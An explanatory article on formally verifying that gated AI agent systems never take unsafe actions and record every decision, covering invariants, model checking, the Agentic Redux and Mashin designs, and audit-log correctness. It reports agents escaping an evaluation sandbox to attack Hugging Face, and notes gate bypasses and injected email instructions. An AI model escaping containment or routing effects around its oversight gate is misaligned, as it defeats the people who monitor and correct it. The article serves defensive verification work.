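# Formal verification of safety and traceability in AI decision systems

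## What does it mean to prove a property of a decision system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called the specification. The proof covers every way the system could behave, including ways that nobody has tried. Hardware and software companies apply formal verification to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI systems that act on their own, such as language-model agents that spend money or edit files.

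An AI decision system of this kind has three parts. A proposer, which may be a language model, a planner or a neural network, suggests an action. A gate allows or refuses it. An executor carries out allowed actions, producing effects, which are changes outside the system such as a payment, a deleted file or a motor command. The names of these parts vary. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a runtime in which a model drafts actions, a "control ring" returns a verdict, and the executor acts only when it receives a single-use token that the ring has issued for that action. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents an architecture in which several sub-agents submit proposed changes to a meta-agent, and only the meta-agent can make those changes. In both designs, the property has to be proved of the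 gate, which is ordinary software with explicit, human-written rules, so the proof doesn't require predicting what the language model will propose.

### States, steps and runs

Sterling gives a small example in which two software agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or do nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or do nothing. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if neither agent can see what the other is doing, both may spend, for a total of $105,000.

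We can reason about such a system by describing it as a machine that moves between states. A state assigns a value to each of the system's variables at one moment. Here the only variable we need is the total spent so far. A step is a move from one state to the next. A run is a sequence of states that begins in the initial state and continues by permitted steps, and a state is reachable if some run leads to it. Without a gate, the reachable totals are $0, $45,000, $60,000 and $105,000. If a gate refuses any purchase that would take the total past $100,000, it refuses the second purchase, whichever agent makes it. The $105,000 total is still a state, but only the first three totals remain reachable.

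*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) formalises this picture as a labelled transition system, a standard model. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions the AI can emit, a set of events at the boundary with the outside world, an initial state, and a relation that lists which event and next state may follow each action in each state. The relation may allow several outcomes for the same action, so the model can leave open whatever its author does not know. A refused proposal appears as a step whose event has no effect.

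What a proof establishes depends on which operations the model treats as a single step. Suppose the gate handles both purchases at once. It reads a total of $0 for agent A, reads a total of $0 for agent B, and then approves both. The total of $105,000 is reachable again, but the simpler model excludes this run because it treats the check and the payment as one indivisible step. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) explicitly states a similar assumption before its proofs, that reading and setting the shared variables are indivisible operations. A proof that relies on this assumption does not apply to a machine that violates it, even though the proof itself is still valid.

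### Safety and liveness

In the same paper, Lamport divides the properties worth proving into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Robert Floyd had already shown how to prove that a program with a single process can stop only with a correct result and that it does eventually stop. Few programs with several processes are supposed to stop, so, as Lamport later recalled, both ideas had to become more general. For the budget, "the total never exceeds $100,000" is a safety property and "every proposal eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. A gate that never answers any proposal satisfies the safety property but violates the liveness property.

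Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences, the allowed ones. A system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any infinite one. Then, for a property P:

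- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point in a run, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Once the total has reached $105,000, a later refund does not change the fact that it exceeded $100,000. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of a run. No finite observation can refute "every proposal eventually gets an answer", because even after a million steps without an answer, the gate may still answer on the next one. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, since ten steps without an answer refute "every proposal gets an answer within ten steps".

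Many requirements combine safety and liveness, for example "the payment eventually goes out, and approval comes before it". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into a run in P. The liveness property contains all runs except those that are in the safety property but outside P. The intersection of these two sets is exactly P. The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof needs an invariant, while a liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps falling as the system works and cannot fall forever, such as the number of proposals still waiting ahead of a given one.

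### Why passed tests do not add up to a proof

A single finite run that violates a safety property refutes it, but successful runs confirm the property only if they cover every case. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write the safety of a program P as the formula ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s): for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation. A passed test establishes the formula for one x and one s, so even a thousand passed tests do not establish it for an untested input. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated evaluation environment through its package registry and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

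Checking individual cases proves a property if the list of cases is known to be complete. In the gated budget example, only three totals are reachable and all three are within the limit, which proves that the total never exceeds it. This method becomes impractical for large systems because a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states. Real machines have billions of bits, and even 64 bits allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, which would take more than 580 years to check at a billion states a second.

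An invariant is a condition that holds in the first state and that every step preserves, so it holds in every reachable state. Proving an invariant therefore avoids the need to list those states. For example, consider the condition that the total of approved purchases is at most $100,000. It holds at the start, when the total is $0. A refusal leaves the total unchanged, and an approval adds an amount x only if the total plus x is at most $100,000. By induction, the condition holds throughout a run of any length. The proof doesn't depend on the number of agents or the particular amounts they request.

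Finding the right invariant is often the hard part of a proof. Lamport wanted to show that a buffer with room for b messages never holds fewer than 0 or more than b. The program compares counters of messages sent and received instead of checking the buffer directly, so the proof needs an extra condition relating the counters to the actual number of messages at each point in the program. Similarly, if a payment gate checks a ledger, an invariant about the ledger doesn't establish anything about actual spending unless someone also proves that the ledger never shows less than the amount spent. No algorithm can find such a proof for every safe program, but people can still find one for a particular program.

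### Model checkers, solvers and proof assistants

A model checker explores all the states of a finite model by starting from the initial state and following every permitted step until no step leads to a new state. The user usually writes the property in temporal logic, where G means "at all times" and F means "at some time", so the budget rule becomes G(total ≤ 100,000). When the property fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, which is a run that ends in the violation. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis report in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, that some people use the tools for this feature alone. Soni checked the control ring over all 291 reachable states of a small model. A deliberately broken version, which let an action bypass the ring, produced a counterexample of four steps, the shortest possible. The method's weakness is that the number of states can grow exponentially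 with the number of processes. A system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion. Clarke and colleagues describe compact symbolic representations that make it possible to check larger models of many kinds of system. Even so, engineers commonly check a simplified or scaled-down model, and the result holds for that model.

A solver such as Z3 works on a set of formulas instead of runs. According to the guide *Getting Started with Z3*, it returns "sat" if some assignment of values makes all the formulas true, "unsat" if none does, and "unknown" if it cannot determine which. To prove a statement, one gives the solver the hypotheses and the negation of the conclusion. If the result is "unsat", the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. For the budget gate, the hypotheses are that the old total is at most $100,000, that the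 old total plus x is at most $100,000, and that the new total is the old total plus x. The negated conclusion is that the new total exceeds $100,000. No numbers satisfy all four formulas, so the step is safe. Without the gate's check, which is the second hypothesis, the solver can return values that break the rule, such as an old total of $45,000 and an x of $60,000.

A program verifier such as Dafny produces these formulas, known as proof obligations, from a program and its specification. According to *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, which uses Z3 to prove each assertion. A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret than a counterexample run. *Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors* (Christakis, Leino and colleagues, 2016) lists genuine errors, spurious warnings and timeouts as the possible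 results. A spurious warning can arise because the verifier relies only on a procedure's declared contract, which may be too weak to support the next assertion even if the procedure is correct. According to the Dafny documentation, too many irrelevant facts can also prevent the solver from finding a proof.

With proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, people search for a proof with help from automation, and the software checks the result. The user builds the proof with commands called tactics, which may be elaborate and may contain bugs. The tactics produce a complete proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks that it proves the stated theorem. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, however complicated the rest of the system is. The Rocq manual calls this the de Bruijn criterion. Kernels have had errors too. A failed attempt leaves an error message and the goals still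 to prove, but these don't show whether the theorem is false or the proof is merely unfinished. Lean lets an author skip a step with the word "sorry", which adds an extra axiom that appears when someone lists what the theorem depends on. *Lean4Agent* (2026) applies Lean to the workflows of language-model agents.

In practice, people combine the families. In *Verifying Safety Properties With the TLA+ Proof System*, Chaudhuri, Doligez and colleagues (2010) first run a model checker on small instances, because it finds mistakes much faster than an attempted proof does. They start the proof only when the checker finds no more errors, and their system then splits it into obligations for solvers and a proof assistant. The proof still takes considerable effort. Theirs is about 130 lines long for Peterson's algorithm, a classic dozen-line method for keeping two processes from using a resource at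 the same time.

### Two demands and three inputs

People want a decision system to prevent every unsafe action from taking effect and to leave a record of what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during execution and afterwards. Neither requirement implies the other. A gate can keep every purchase within budget without recording any of them, and a system that overspends can still record every dollar accurately. Sterling therefore proves two theorems, one that the invariants always hold and one that every decision enters an append-only log.

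The second demand requires distinguishing the run from the audit log. The run is the sequence of states the system actually goes through. The audit log is a stored record of proposals, decisions and actions, and it can be incomplete or wrong. A specification can compare the two only if the log is one of the variables in the state, alongside the money or the files.

Verifying either safety or traceability requires three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The question is whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. In the budget example, the system is the gate with its running total, the property is the spending limit, and the environment includes the agents and the bank. If the bank adds a fee after approval, the same gate can overspend, even though only the environment has changed. A proof is stronger when the environment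 model allows more behaviors, but allowing more can also make the proof impossible. For example, no braking system can be proven to prevent collisions if the model lets other cars move in any way at all.

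## How is "never executes an unsafe action" stated and proved?

To prove that a system never executes an unsafe action, someone first has to define the unsafe outcome as a condition on the model. The usual proof then finds an invariant that rules this outcome out. Write Init(s) if the system can start in state s, Step(s, s′) if it can move from s to s′ in one step, and Bad(s) if s must never occur. A condition I proves the system safe if it meets three obligations:

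- Start: if Init(s), then I(s).
- Preservation: if I(s) and Step(s, s′), then I(s′).
- Exclusion: if I(s), then not Bad(s).

Start and preservation make I an invariant, and exclusion then guarantees that no reachable state is bad.

Preservation is usually the hardest to meet, because it covers every state that satisfies I, whether or not any run reaches it. Suppose a budget gate stores the amount remaining and approves purchases up to that amount. The condition "the total spent is at most $100,000" holds in every reachable state, but it fails preservation. It permits a state with $90,000 spent and $50,000 still marked as remaining, where the gate would approve a $45,000 purchase. The proof needs a stronger condition, which adds that the two figures sum to $100,000 and that the amount remaining is never negative. An approval moves money from one figure to the other, so the sum stays the same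 and the stronger condition passes.

### Local checks on a shared budget

In Sterling's budget example, let a and b be the amounts that agents A and B have spent. A state is bad if a + b exceeds $100,000. Suppose each agent checks only its own spending against the limit.

One candidate invariant is "a ≤ 100,000 and b ≤ 100,000". It meets start and preservation, since each agent's check enforces one of the two limits. It fails exclusion because the bad state a = 45,000, b = 60,000 satisfies it. Another candidate, "a + b ≤ 100,000", meets start and exclusion but fails preservation. After A spends $45,000, B's check still passes, and B's purchase takes the total to $105,000. No condition can meet all three requirements, because a bad state is reachable.

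A single gate that tests the combined total repairs the proof, because "a + b ≤ 100,000" then survives every purchase it approves.

Dividing the $100,000 budget so that the agents could keep their local checks would rule out at least one purchase, because the two purchases add up to $105,000. For example, giving A $45,000 leaves $55,000 for B, which is $5,000 too little for B's purchase. The gate can instead let whichever agent asks first go ahead. Sterling calls a set of invariants coordination-requiring when two actions each preserve it from the same state but can break it if agents apply them independently. Database researchers call the resulting failure write skew.

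Sterling designed the architecture for a medical billing problem of the same kind. Arizona's public health insurance program, AHCCCS, covers three definitive urine drug tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days, but only one every seven days for a patient who has been abstinent for 30 days or fewer. A patient in the first group has a negative definitive test on March 23. On March 26 a preliminary test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test to confirm the result. A billing agent using the old abstinence figure would count two tests in 90 days and classify the second as covered. But the positive result has moved the patient into the stricter group, where a second test within seven days isn't covered. To catch the error, a check has to use the clinical and billing records together.

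### The Invariant Preservation theorem

Sterling's architecture is called Agentic Redux, after Redux, a JavaScript library that sends every change to an application's state through one component. Each agent sees only the slice of the state that its role needs. A domain module supplies the rules for a particular application: the possible states and actions, an ordered list of invariants, and a function, applyMutation, that computes the state an action would produce. The meta-agent, which is the gate, is a fixed procedure rather than a language model. When an agent proposes action a in state s at time t, the meta-agent does the following:

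1. It computes a candidate state ŝ = applyMutation(s, a, t).
2. It evaluates the invariants on ŝ in order. Each returns "pass", "reject" or "escalate".
3. At the first result other than "pass", it stops and keeps the state s.
4. If every invariant passes, it makes ŝ the new state.

Under the Invariant Preservation theorem, every reachable domain state satisfies the invariants if the initial state does. The theorem holds for every domain module, every well-typed program that uses the architecture, and every sequence ω of outside inputs. The sequence ω contains each language-model response, tool result and timestamp, along with each choice of which agent goes next. The theorem therefore holds even if the models propose arbitrary actions of the declared type, in any order, which is called the arbitrary-proposer assumption. Kang and Kim make a similar point about AI-written code and proofs, where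 the checker's verdict is equally reliable whether the model has learned something or guessed luckily.

The proof is an induction on the number of steps. The initial state satisfies the invariants by hypothesis. For the next step there are two cases:

- The step leaves the domain state alone. Asking an agent for a proposal, rejecting a proposal and escalating one are all of this kind. The invariants held before the step, so they hold after it.
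- The step is an approval. The new state is ŝ, and the meta-agent approves only if every invariant passes on ŝ, so the invariants hold.

The approval case works only because the meta-agent tests the state after the action. If it tested the state before the action, the budget invariant would hold with $45,000 spent, and B's purchase would then break it. Testing the old state together with the requested amount would be better, but the proof would then depend on applyMutation doing what the request describes. If a bug made it add $60,000 for a $45,000 request, the test could pass and the new state could still be over budget. Such bugs are a realistic concern because Sterling has a language model write the domain module from a human-written description of the field. When the meta-agent tests ŝ, a wrong calculation leads either to a refusal or to a state that still satisfies the invariants.

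The theorem requires applyMutation to be a pure function, meaning it computes a result and does nothing else. If the real code charged a credit card while computing ŝ, a rejection would come too late to prevent the charge. The theorem also treats the test and the commit as one indivisible step and lets ω put simultaneous proposals in some order. Even work on concurrency makes this kind of simplification. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports 274 machine-checked proof obligations, but its proofs linking abstract models to more detailed ones describe one logical operation at a time.

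### When a human can override the gate

Both of Sterling's applications add a human supervisor, the counselor, who decides escalated proposals. Escalating a proposal queues it and stops all other adjudication until the counselor responds. The counselor can then commit any state of the right type, including one that violates the invariants.

According to the paper's introduction, the system still preserves the invariants when a counselor is involved. However, the extended theorem also assumes that every state the counselor commits satisfies the invariants, so it assumes for human decisions what it proves for automatic ones. That is a reasonable division of responsibility in a clinic, but it means the guarantee that "no reachable state violates an invariant" depends partly on the clinic's staff.

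Suppose A has spent $45,000 and the counselor lets B spend $60,000 as well, bringing the total to $105,000. The theorem no longer applies to this run, but the argument about approvals does, because it assumes nothing about the earlier state. The next state the meta-agent approves must satisfy every invariant, so it will approve nothing until someone proposes an action that brings the total down to $100,000 in a single step. It would reject even a $3,000 refund, because the total would still be $102,000.

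Once any invariant has triggered an escalation, the counselor may also commit a state that violates a different invariant, even one that returns only "pass" or "reject". The software evaluates every invariant on the counselor's state, but only to record the results. It could instead refuse the commit if certain invariants failed and let the counselor override the others. The original induction would then prove that those certain invariants hold in every run, whatever the counselor did.

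### Conditions on states and conditions on steps

The domain state in Agentic Redux is a record inside a program. If the record shows $45,000 and the payment service sends $60,000, every invariant still holds. A property that rules this out has to cover the payment itself.

One way is to write a condition P(s, a, e, s′) on whole steps, where s is the state before, a the action, e the effect and s′ the state after. For the budget, P could require that a payment of x dollars happens only if the action is a purchase of x dollars and the new total equals the old total plus x and is at most $100,000. The proof still needs an invariant I, with the same start and preservation obligations. Exclusion now requires that if I(s) holds and the system can move from s to s′ through action a with effect e, then P(s, a, e, s′) holds. Moon and Varshney use this approach for PocketFlow, a small framework for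 language-model workflows. Their policy concerns events at the boundary with the outside world and leads to three invariants on the state.

Conditions on states can also express rules about the past if the state stores enough of it. Sterling's second application handles the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, and one of its rules limits how many reports a maintainer receives within a certain period. The meta-agent can test this on a single state because the state includes the earlier reports. The rule that a fix normally comes before disclosure becomes a condition that applies only to states in which disclosure has happened. In principle, storing the entire run so far in the state turns any safety property into a condition on states, but someone then has to prove that the stored history is accurate.

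A condition on steps avoids some of this bookkeeping, but it covers only the effects that appear in the model. Both forms must therefore assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect available to the AI passes through the verified gate. For example, an agent that knows the company's card number could spend money without going through the gate, and neither form would limit how much.

### Programs that never end

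Some agents run indefinitely, so their safety can't depend on a final result. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) represents a program as an interaction tree, which may be infinite. Each node returns a final value, takes a silent internal step, or performs a visible event and branches on every possible response. A call to a language model, for example, has a branch for every possible reply.

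McCann defines safety for these trees coinductively. Under such a definition, a tree is safe unless some finite path through it breaks a rule, so a program can be safe without terminating. The proof technique is similar to the invariant method, with the rest of the program in place of the state. One chooses a condition on programs, then shows that any program satisfying it obeys the rule at its first node and that every possible continuation also satisfies the condition.

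The proofs concern Mashin, a runtime for AI workflows. Programs in Mashin emit directives, such as requests to call a model, fetch a web page or write to a database. A governance operator first makes four yes-or-no checks on each directive, including one on trust and one on permission. If all four pass, a component called the handler carries out the directive, and the operator emits three more governance events, one of which records provenance. If any check fails, the program enters an endless silent loop and the directive has no effect.

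McCann's safety predicate, gov_safe, carries a flag that is meant to show whether governance has given permission. The main theorem is that every program run through the operator satisfies gov_safe with the flag initially false, whatever the handler does. The Rocq definition printed in the paper has these rules:

- Returning a value is always safe, and a silent step leaves the flag unchanged.
- A governance check sets the flag to true, whether the check passes or fails.
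- An effect is safe only if the flag is true, and it leaves the flag true.

McCann describes gov_safe as capturing whether a program performs input and output only under governance authorization. The printed rules require much less, because none of them resets the flag to false. Once the flag is true, any continuation satisfies the rules. When the flag starts out false, gov_safe excludes only programs whose first visible event is an effect. A program that makes one check, receives a refusal and then sends a thousand payments satisfies gov_safe. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) contains the same rule for effects, so a slip in one paper doesn't explain the problem.

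McCann addresses vacuity, writing that "A predicate that accepts everything proves nothing" and proving that an effect without any check fails gov_safe. But that lemma covers only an effect that comes before every check. An operator that made one check per directive and ignored the result would also satisfy the main theorem.

Mashin's operator runs the handler only if all four checks pass, so a refused directive has no effects in the model. McCann also proves, for a more concrete specification of the interpreter, that a denied directive performs no input or output. However, the main theorem does not require the operator to block refused directives, so it would remain provable even if a programmer later changed the operator to ignore refusals.

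### What a stronger predicate would need

*Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) gives a stricter definition of gov_safe. There, only a passed check sets the flag to true, a failed check sets it to false, and each effect sets it to false again. The same paper calls a finite sequence of events well-governed if at least one passed check comes somewhere before every effect. The three conditions disagree on simple cases:

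| Events, in order | gov_safe as printed in Rocq | Well-governed sequence | Stricter gov_safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Failed check, effect | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Passed check, effect, effect | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Passed check, effect, failed check, effect | allowed | allowed | excluded |

The stricter definition matches McCann's description much better, but the main theorem is false under it. The theorem allows any handler, and a handler may perform several effects for one directive, for instance by resending a web request that timed out. The flag would be false when the handler sent the second request. McCann's Rocq proof explicitly relies on one round of checks covering all of a handler's effects.

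Even the stricter definition doesn't tie a check to a particular action. A check event in the model records the stage, such as trust or permission, but not the directive under review. A passed check for reading a file could therefore count as approval for a payment, as long as the payment came next. One passed check would also satisfy the definition, although the operator requires four.

A stronger predicate would replace the flag with a permission that names a specific directive. The permission would be created only after that directive had passed all four checks, would cover only that directive's effects, and would end when the handler finished. The theorem would then no longer hold for every possible handler. It would require a proof or an assumption that each handler produces only the effects its directive allows, for example that the handler for a file read only reads files.

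Other designs already tie permission to the action. Soni's runtime does this with single-use tokens. In *APPA* (2026), a system that controls how information flows through language-model agents, each ruling covers a single dispatch and never persists across a change of state. That last condition matters in the budget example, where an approval for B's $60,000 purchase is correct while the total is $0 but has to lapse if A spends $45,000 before B uses it.

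### What a gate can enforce by refusing

The gate described so far prevents violations by refusing actions. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a mechanism that monitors a run and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and no initial part of a compliant run may contain a violation.

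The gate can't enforce a liveness property because it has to decide using only the run so far, which can never refute such a property. Information-flow policies may also be unenforceable, for a different reason. Whether an email reveals a secret may depend on whether the agent would have sent the same email if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A gate can instead enforce a cruder rule, such as "no outside email after reading the secret file", but this also blocks harmless messages.

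Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata. The automaton's state summarises the run so far, and each state has a transition for every action the policy permits next. If the program attempts an action that has no transition, the mechanism stops the program. For the budget, the state is the total spent, and a purchase has a transition only if the new total is at most $100,000. For the email rule, the state needs to record only whether the agent has read the file.

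A gate can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them, because it can prevent some steps and only observe others. For instance, it can't enforce a deadline for answering proposals by refusing actions, since it can't stop time from passing. The budget limit has the same problem if the bank adds a fee after approval. In terms of the three obligations, the invariant must still hold after every step the gate can't refuse. If no fee exceeds $50, the proof works again if the gate counts an extra $50 for each purchase when it tests the total.

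A gate that refuses everything satisfies any safety property that holds when nothing happens, so a safety theorem doesn't show that the system is useful. McCann's second main result, which *Effect-Transparent Governance* calls semantic transparency, partly addresses this by showing that if every check passes, the governed program performs the same effects in the same order and returns the same results as it would without governance. This rules out an operator that alters permitted work, but not one that refuses too much. In McCann's model, a refusal also makes the program loop forever without making further progress, whereas an Agentic Redux system can continue with the next proposal after a rejection.

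A gate that can delay actions as well as refuse them can enforce "every shipment has a matching payment". This is not a safety property, because a payment made after the shipment can still satisfy it. The gate holds each shipment until its payment arrives, then releases it.

All of these methods also require that refusing an action be safe. Refusing a payment leaves the total unchanged, so the budget invariant still holds. But a moving car stays on its current course when a steering command is refused, so its gate needs a safe action to replace the refused command.

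## How is "every decision is recorded" stated and proved?

The informal requirement that "every decision is recorded" combines several claims about how the audit log relates to the run, and a log can satisfy some of them while violating others.

### Claims about a run and its log

Let logᵢ be the log in state i of a run, and logᵢ[k] its k-th entry. Write Dec(i) if the gate makes a decision in the step from state i to state i+1, and About(e, i) if entry e is a record of that decision. If the log starts empty, the main claims are:

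- Nothing is missing: if Dec(i), then About(logᵢ₊₁[k], i) for some k.
- Nothing is invented: for every entry logₙ[k], there is an i < n such that Dec(i) and About(logₙ[k], i).
- The content is correct: if About(e, i), then e gives the action, time and outcome of decision i.
- Refusals have reasons: if About(e, i) and the gate refused the action, then e names a rule that the action would have broken.
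- Entries are in order: if About(logₙ[k], i), About(logₙ[m], j) and i < j, then k < m.
- Nothing changes later: logᵢ is a prefix of logᵢ₊₁, meaning that logᵢ₊₁ begins with all the entries of logᵢ, unaltered.

Suppose the gate approves agent A's $45,000 purchase and refuses agent B's $60,000 purchase. A log that lists only A's purchase is missing a decision. A log that lists both purchases as approved has an entry for each decision but gives the wrong outcome for B. A log that records both decisions correctly but lists A's purchase twice satisfies all six claims, yet an auditor who added up the approved amounts would get $90,000. Ruling out that log requires a seventh claim, that each decision has exactly one entry.

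The first claim is a safety property because it requires the entry to exist in the next state. "Every decision is eventually recorded" would be a liveness property, so no finite log could refute it.

### The Audit Log Integrity theorem

Sterling proves a theorem of this kind for Agentic Redux, the architecture in which a fixed meta-agent decides on every proposal. The Audit Log Integrity theorem has five clauses:

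1. An approval adds one entry with the tag "approved", the action, the timestamp and an empty slot for the reason.
2. A rejection or escalation adds one entry with the corresponding tag, the action and the timestamp. The reason slot contains the identifier of an invariant that failed on the proposed state, along with the message that the invariant returned.
3. No other kind of step changes the log.
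4. The log before any step is a prefix of the log after it.
5. Each decision makes the log exactly one entry longer.

The last two clauses follow from looking at each kind of step. A decision can end in approval, rejection or escalation, and in all three cases the meta-agent's procedure adds a single entry e to the end of the log. The remaining steps ask an agent for a proposal or pass values around inside the program, and they copy the log unchanged. So for every step j, one of two equations holds:

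- If the step is a decision, logⱼ₊₁ = logⱼ followed by e.
- Otherwise, logⱼ₊₁ = logⱼ.

In both cases logⱼ is a prefix of logⱼ₊₁, which proves clause 4. A prefix of a prefix is also a prefix, so by induction an entry keeps its position and content in every later state. The first equation also gives |logⱼ₊₁| = |logⱼ| + 1, which proves clause 5. Over the first n steps, the log grows by exactly the number of decisions in those steps. The k-th new entry therefore belongs to the k-th decision, so the entries are in the same order as the decisions, and none is missing, invented or duplicated.

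The theorem is about decisions, but since only an approval can change the domain state, every change to the recorded budget also has an "approved" entry. Like the safety theorem, it relies on effect exclusivity, and it doesn't cover payments that bypass the gate. But it doesn't assume that the run begins in a state that satisfies the invariants, so the log is complete even if the budget is overspent from the start.

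The proof is short because the procedure that makes the decision also writes the entry, and the model treats both as one step. The theorem therefore nearly restates the design. An implementation that saved the new state before writing the entry could crash in between, leaving a change without an entry. Sterling reports that a language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and that earlier versions of some proofs had errors. Clauses 4 and 5, at least, are easy to check by hand.

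### The log of the budget run

Sterling's paper doesn't print a log for the budget example, but the definitions determine what it would contain. With invented times, names and wording, it looks like this if A asks first:

| Entry | Time | Outcome | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | approved | A spends $45,000 | none |
| 2 | 09:01 | rejected | B spends $60,000 | BUDGET_LIMIT: "total would be $105,000" |

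The theorem also covers the case where B asks first. The log then shows B's purchase as approved and A's as rejected, with the same total in the message.

The budget rule could instead return "escalate", which sends B's purchase to the counselor, who is the human supervisor. If the counselor approves it, the log gains a third entry containing the counselor's identity, the committed state, a reference to the escalation and the result of every invariant on the new state. An auditor can then see who made the commit and that it broke the budget limit. Sterling proves a separate theorem that, in such logs, each counselor entry refers to one earlier escalation and no two refer to the same one. The proof depends on every entry having a new identifier, but the definition of the meta-agent's procedure doesn't specify how it chooses identifiers.

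### What the entries leave out

Sterling calls the theorem "purely structural", since it establishes which steps add entries and what those entries look like. The entry for B's purchase would be the same whether the agent was paying a genuine invoice or following an instruction that an attacker had hidden in an email. The entry omits the language model's prompt and reply, and the slice of the state that the agent saw, so the log shows why the gate refused the purchase but not why the agent proposed it.

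The logged reasons for refusals are also limited. The meta-agent stops at the first invariant that fails, so the entry for an action that breaks three rules names only one. The theorem guarantees that the logged message is the one the invariant returned, but a badly written invariant can return a misleading message. For approvals, the paper's introduction describes a log that holds the new state and a proof that all invariants hold, but the formal definition of an entry includes neither.

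The log can also miss proposals that never reach a decision. In Sterling's calculus, a client program repeatedly asks agents for proposals and submits them to the meta-agent. Under the typing rules, this program can discard a proposal, which leaves no entry. It can also submit an action that no agent proposed, and the entry will look like any other. The log is therefore complete for decisions, but someone would have to prove separately that the client program submits every proposal faithfully.

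The theorem guarantees the order of entries by position in the log, not by timestamp. Timestamps come from outside the model, and nothing requires them to increase. If the clock jumps back an hour between two entries, the second can have an earlier timestamp than the first.

### Soundness and completeness against a logging specification

Agentic Redux fixes the content of an entry in advance, but organizations need different information for different purposes. Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016), in *Correct Audit Logging*, give a definition that works for any choice. A logging specification LS is a function that takes a run τ and returns the information that the log ought to contain. Write ⌊L⌋ for the information in a log L, and X ≤ Y if Y contains at least as much information as X. Then:

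- L is sound if ⌊L⌋ ≤ LS(τ), so the log contains nothing beyond what the specification asks for.
- L is complete if LS(τ) ≤ ⌊L⌋, so the log contains everything the specification asks for.

The example is a hospital's "break the glass" policy. Doctors normally can't open certain patient files, but in an emergency they can override the restriction, on the understanding that the system will then log what they read. The specification is a logical rule with three conditions.

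The log should record that user u read file d at time t if d contains patient information and u broke the glass before t. Suppose a doctor reads Ann's file with ordinary permission, breaks the glass, and then reads Bob's and Carol's files. A log with only Bob's file is sound but incomplete, and if Carol's information leaks, investigators will overlook the doctor. A log with all three files is complete but unsound. Soundness here excludes true entries that the rule doesn't require, as well as false ones, because excessive logging slows systems down and produces logs too large to use.

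Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues also show how to make an existing program log correctly. Their algorithm inserts a command to note the call at the start of each relevant function. In the function whose calls may need logging, it inserts a second command, which checks whether the rule now applies and writes an entry if it does. They prove that the rewritten program behaves like the original apart from logging, and that its logs are sound and complete for the class of specifications they consider. The proof holds even if the original program is hostile, but it assumes that the compiler, the rewriting algorithm and the runtime environment can be trusted, and it does not cover tampering with the finished log. They used this model to build a tool for OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system.

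They also prove that correct logging is a safety property, provided that a program logs each piece of information as soon as the specification requires it. Their algorithm handles rules triggered by events that have happened. A later report, *Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems with Negative Triggers* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021), extends the specifications for concurrent systems to include negative triggers, which would suit a rule such as "log every payment that had no earlier approval".

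A log can be sound and complete but still useless. If the specification requires no entries, an empty log vacuously meets both conditions. A less obvious failure occurs if the hospital's software has a second function that exports patient files and the rule mentions only "read". Exports then leave no entry, but the log is still complete by definition. Sterling's theorem has the same limitation, because its implicit specification covers the meta-agent's decisions but not the agents' reasons.

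### Checking a policy against an incomplete log

Completeness determines what an auditor can conclude from a missing entry. If the log is provably complete and contains no approval for a $60,000 purchase, the gate never approved one. If it may be incomplete, the auditor doesn't know. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, handle such cases by giving each basic statement one of three values: true, false or unknown. They distinguish four reasons why a log may not settle a statement:

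- It requires human judgment, such as whether a death was suspicious.
- It concerns the future.
- The relevant records are stored somewhere else.
- The log doesn't show every past state.

The reduce algorithm takes a log and a policy and returns a residual policy, which contains only the parts that the log doesn't yet determine. It replaces each basic statement with "true" or "false" if the log determines its value and otherwise leaves it in place. Rules about "every message" are harder to check because there are infinitely many possible messages. The algorithm therefore accepts such a rule only in the form "for every x that satisfies condition c, φ holds", and only if a preliminary check shows that finitely many values of x satisfy c in any given log and that a program can compute them. It checks φ for those values and keeps the rule for any others that appear later.

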